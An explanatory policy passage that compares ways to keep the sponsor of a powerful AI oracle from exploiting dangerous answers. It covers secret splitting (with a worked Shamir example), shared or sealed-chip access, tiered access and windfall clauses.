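| Design | Premise it undercuts | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
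| Not asking the question | Someone must know the answer | Reportedly, at OpenAI |
| Deleting the answer after review | The holders can act on it | Possible, but hard to prove to outsiders |
| Splitting the answer among several parties | The holders can act on it | Common for cryptographic keys, but no public example for AI answers |
| Giving rivals equal access | Outsiders lack the answer | Among chosen companies, but not between rival states |
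| Requiring several states' approval | The sponsor can act alone | No |
| Tiered access under a public body | Nothing effective stops the holders | Only in versions that companies run themselves |
| Sharing the proceeds | None, though it reduces the gain | OpenAI once capped its investors' returns |

### Leaving the question unasked

If nobody asks an oracle how to break a cipher, no reviewer has to read the method and no sponsor can use it. OpenAI reportedly took this approach when it told staff to stop giving its models certain mathematical problems. But defenders learn nothing either, so people may keep using a weak cipher. Staff also have to recognise a dangerous question before they ask it. A question about cheaper fertiliser sounds harmless, but the answer might describe an explosive.

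One developer's decision not to ask an AI a question achieves little if another developer asks it. States could agree to ban the question everywhere, but *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, explains why they would struggle to check compliance. Inspectors could regularly interview researchers about their work, but the researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its secret research programmes, and a state with no such programme would find it hard to prove that. Few people can advance the most capable AI, so other states might notice if a government hired them for a secret project, but putting a forbidden question to an existing oracle requires no hiring.

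### Deleting the answer

Destroying an answer after review removes the details its holders would need to act on it, but it also removes the chance to prepare. If terrorists later worked out the same pathogen recipe, scientists would have to start on a vaccine without the reviewing body's copy.

Proving that an answer is gone is much harder than deleting it. *The Closing Window* describes the same problem for the files that make up a trained model, and calls it unsolved. The leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training puts copies on many chips, and engineers save many versions along the way. Even complete logs would not prove that no copy remains, because someone might have extracted one by measuring signals that the hardware gives off. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider.

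A written answer is far smaller than a model, and a reviewer could photograph it. So even if a body honestly deletes its archive and can no longer use it, its rivals may not be convinced and would then plan as though a copy survives. The rivals have good reason to worry if the body still has the oracle.

### Splitting a secret

Splitting an answer among several people keeps it available for an emergency and stops any one of them from using it alone. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with an older puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. There are 462 possible groups of five, and each group needs its own lock that none of its members can open but each of the other six scientists can.

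Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. If the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, any three points on the curve reveal it, but two do not. To split the number 42 so that any three of five parties can rebuild it:

1. Choose a prime number larger than the secret, such as 101. All the arithmetic wraps round at 101, as hours do at 12, so 150 becomes 49.
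2. Choose two random numbers from 0 to 100, say 15 and 7, and use them to write the curve $q(x)=42+15x+7x^2$.
3. Give each party the value of the curve at its own number. Party 1 gets 64, party 2 gets 100, party 3 gets 49, party 4 gets 12 and party 5 gets 90.
4. Destroy the original number and the curve.

If parties 1, 2 and 3 meet, they can calculate the value at zero:

$$q(0)=3q(1)-3q(2)+q(3)=192-300+49=-59.$$

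Adding 101 gives 42. Any other three parties get the same result with different multipliers.

If only parties 1 and 2 meet, they learn nothing about the secret except that it lies between 0 and 100, which they already knew. If the third piece is 49, the secret is 42, and if it is 50, the secret is 43. Each of the 101 possible third pieces gives a different secret, and all are equally likely. For a long document, a body would encrypt the text and split the key.

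The method protects against leaks as well as misuse. Suppose each of five holders has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. If each has the whole answer, the chance that it leaks is about 5% a year. If they have pieces and a thief needs three, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. Shamir also showed how to issue new pieces for the same secret, so that a thief cannot combine old pieces with new ones. If two holders lose their pieces, the other three can still rebuild the answer.

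If all five parties must agree, any one of them can block the rest, and Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyse a group. Requiring only two to agree removes that veto, but a sponsor then has to bribe only two people.

Organisations already protect important keys this way. ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses, has given seven people parts of a backup key for the system that authenticates internet names, and recovering the key takes five of them.

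Splitting a secret among several holders protects dangerous answers less well than cryptographic keys, because somebody has usually read the answer before software splits it. Once three holders combine their pieces of a pathogen recipe to make a vaccine, everyone present knows the recipe. A sponsor that keeps the AI that produced the answer can also ask it again, without needing the pieces.

A body could make better use of Shamir's scheme by locking the oracle so that it runs only when three of five parties insert cards, each holding one piece of the key. The sponsor could then no longer question the oracle in secret, provided that the sponsor had no other copy of the model. Shamir describes a similar arrangement for a company that wants any three executives to be able to sign a cheque. Each executive carries a card with one piece of the signing key. A machine combines the pieces, signs the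 cheque and destroys its temporary copy of the key, so the executives never see it.

### Equal access and the risk of leaks

Another way to remove an advantage is to give rivals the same knowledge. Forethought proposes sharing advanced capabilities with several independent stakeholders so that no small group has exclusive access. The forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that Mythos is more directly relevant to exclusive access than to any other coup risk. Glasswing, which grew to about 200 organisations, gave competitors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft the same model. But Anthropic chose the members and could withdraw their access. A legislature or court that relied on a developer for access in this way would not be independent of it.

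Wider access also makes a leak more likely, just as the risk of a release grew with the number of groups that had the pathogen recipe. Using the same illustrative 1% chance per holder, the table compares the risk of at least one leak with the holder's edge, measured by Kyle's single-round model of insider trading. It assumes that the holders all trade on the secret without coordinating, and that a sole holder would expect to make $500,000.

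| Holders | Chance of a leak in a year | Expected profit of each holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $500,000 |
| 2 | 2% | $236,000 |
| 10 | 10% | $29,000 |
| 50 | 39% | $2,800 |
| 200 | 87% | $350 |

Going from one holder to ten removes 94% of the first holder's profit and adds about 9 percentage points to the risk of a leak. Going from ten to 200 removes most of the remaining 6% and adds another 77 points. If other secrets behave similarly, sharing with a few real rivals gives most of the benefit with a small part of the risk.

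Military secrets may be an exception. A state can tell ten allies how to break a cipher without losing any advantage over its enemies, so the effect of sharing depends on whether the new holders are rivals. The leak figures are also rough, because some holders guard secrets better than others and one spy may steal from several of them.

The harm from a leak depends on what the answer contains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a published "cookbook" for biological weapons would be available to attackers indefinitely. It argues that publishing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons. Even ten holders may be too many for a pathogen recipe. A leak of the battery discovery would not harm the public, and publishing it is the simplest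 way to give everyone equal access.

Researchers have proposed a way for a leading state to share a model with rival states without handing over its files. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip sealed in an enclosure with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it erases its secret keys and can also disable the chip. A leading state could put its model on such chips in a rival's data centre. The rival could use the model privately and permanently, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that the leader could charge a market price.

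Neither state could see what the other asked the model, so safety would depend on safeguards inside it. Aarne and Petrie also point out that a state with more computing power could still use the same model more widely. If the United States and China shared a model only with each other, both governments would keep an advantage over other countries and over their own citizens.

Sharing among allies would be politically easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led project that would train a model on jointly bought chips. Licensed companies or public bodies in member states could then adapt copies and offer them in their own countries. Members would depend less on the United States, but the whole bloc would have an advantage over any country outside the project.

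### Chips that need several states' approval

Sealed chips could also be built to work only after several states agree. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval for steps such as large new training runs. Under a related design in *Resourced Authority* (2026), each chip needs a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. Whoever holds the signing key controls whether the chips can run. The holder could be a regulator or a group of representatives, a set number of whom must agree to sign.

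This would stop a sponsor from running the oracle alone, but it would not let the signatories review each question. In that design the chip checks its licence locally and does not contact the signatories while the model runs. They would approve an amount of computing, and the sponsor could use part of it to break ciphers. Hardware could not easily prevent this because misuse often depends on what people do with a result after it leaves the chip, as Aarne and Petrie observe.

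A state could also use its veto to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie think this is partly useful, since it would let states that are behind demand slower progress or a share of the technology. They are more worried that one state might secretly find a flaw in the chips, use it to free its own chips from the rules, and then refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving it the only state not bound by the agreement. An oracle that is good at finding flaws could presumably help a state do this.

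Nobody has built such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and gave shared control of training runs the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". Its designers have not settled how to choose the signatories or what happens when one fails to reply. Licences like these would also need on-chip metering, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it and another 4 years to deploy it widely. That total of 5.5 to 8 years is far longer than the few months by which one developer's model now leads another's. Many states would also object to letting foreign governments switch off their computers.

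### Tiered access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose restricting access to AI systems according to how dangerous they are. Anyone could use AI designed for learning, even anonymously. Users would have to register for more capable research systems, and would face stricter checks as the systems became more powerful. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable AI, under agreements that require their use to be recorded and allow a supervisor to end it.

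A public body, such as a national AI safety institute, would place each system in a tier according to its capability, its autonomy, its intended field, and its purpose and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply. An oracle would get the lowest score for autonomy because it only responds to prompts, but a very capable one would still belong in the top tier.

The proposal would spread most AI widely, but those with access to the most capable systems would keep an advantage. Toh and Jain expect those systems to be used in defence and finance, where breaking a cipher or making a market-moving discovery is worth most. The remaining safeguards, the records and the power to withdraw access, may deter misuse. Small laboratories would also have to spend time and money getting approval.

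Anthropic and OpenAI already offer different levels of access to their most capable models, so tiered access is feasible. But the companies choose who gets access, sometimes under government pressure. No independent public body yet runs the kind of system that Toh and Jain describe.

### Sharing the proceeds

Spreading money is safer than spreading dangerous knowledge. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes distributing the gains from AI for the common good. As the Centre for the Governance of AI summarises it, AI companies would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could not earn without AI breakthroughs that transform the economy.

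A rule that takes back profits from a withheld answer works only if investigators can trace the profits to that answer. A Windfall Clause avoids this problem by counting all of a company's profits, whatever their source. But it applies only when those profits are enormous. If a clause took 20% of annual profits above $1 trillion, a sponsor that made $50 million by trading on the battery discovery would owe nothing. Like a surrender rule, a Windfall Clause does not cover spying.

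O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise is lawful under American corporate law because its expected cost is low, and that it could earn a company goodwill, attract socially minded staff and reduce political risk. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of owing $200 billion, the expected cost is $200 million. If the chance rises to 1 in 10, the expected cost is $20 billion, and shareholders have much more reason to object. Companies are therefore most likely to sign while success still looks remote.

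Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) similarly argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that, while nobody knows who will win, most people should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of a fortune. They add that fairness requires compensating people who bear AI's risks without having chosen them, such as a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. Sharing could also become cheap. If the world economy grew to about 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay everyone $40,000 a year.

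Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. But a donation does not give anyone that control, because a company could pay everyone in the world generously and still decide alone what people may ask its oracle.

No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest anyone has come is OpenAI, which in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its controlling non-profit. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit took a stake of about 26% instead. By then the company was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so investors had much more reason to care about the cap than in 2019.
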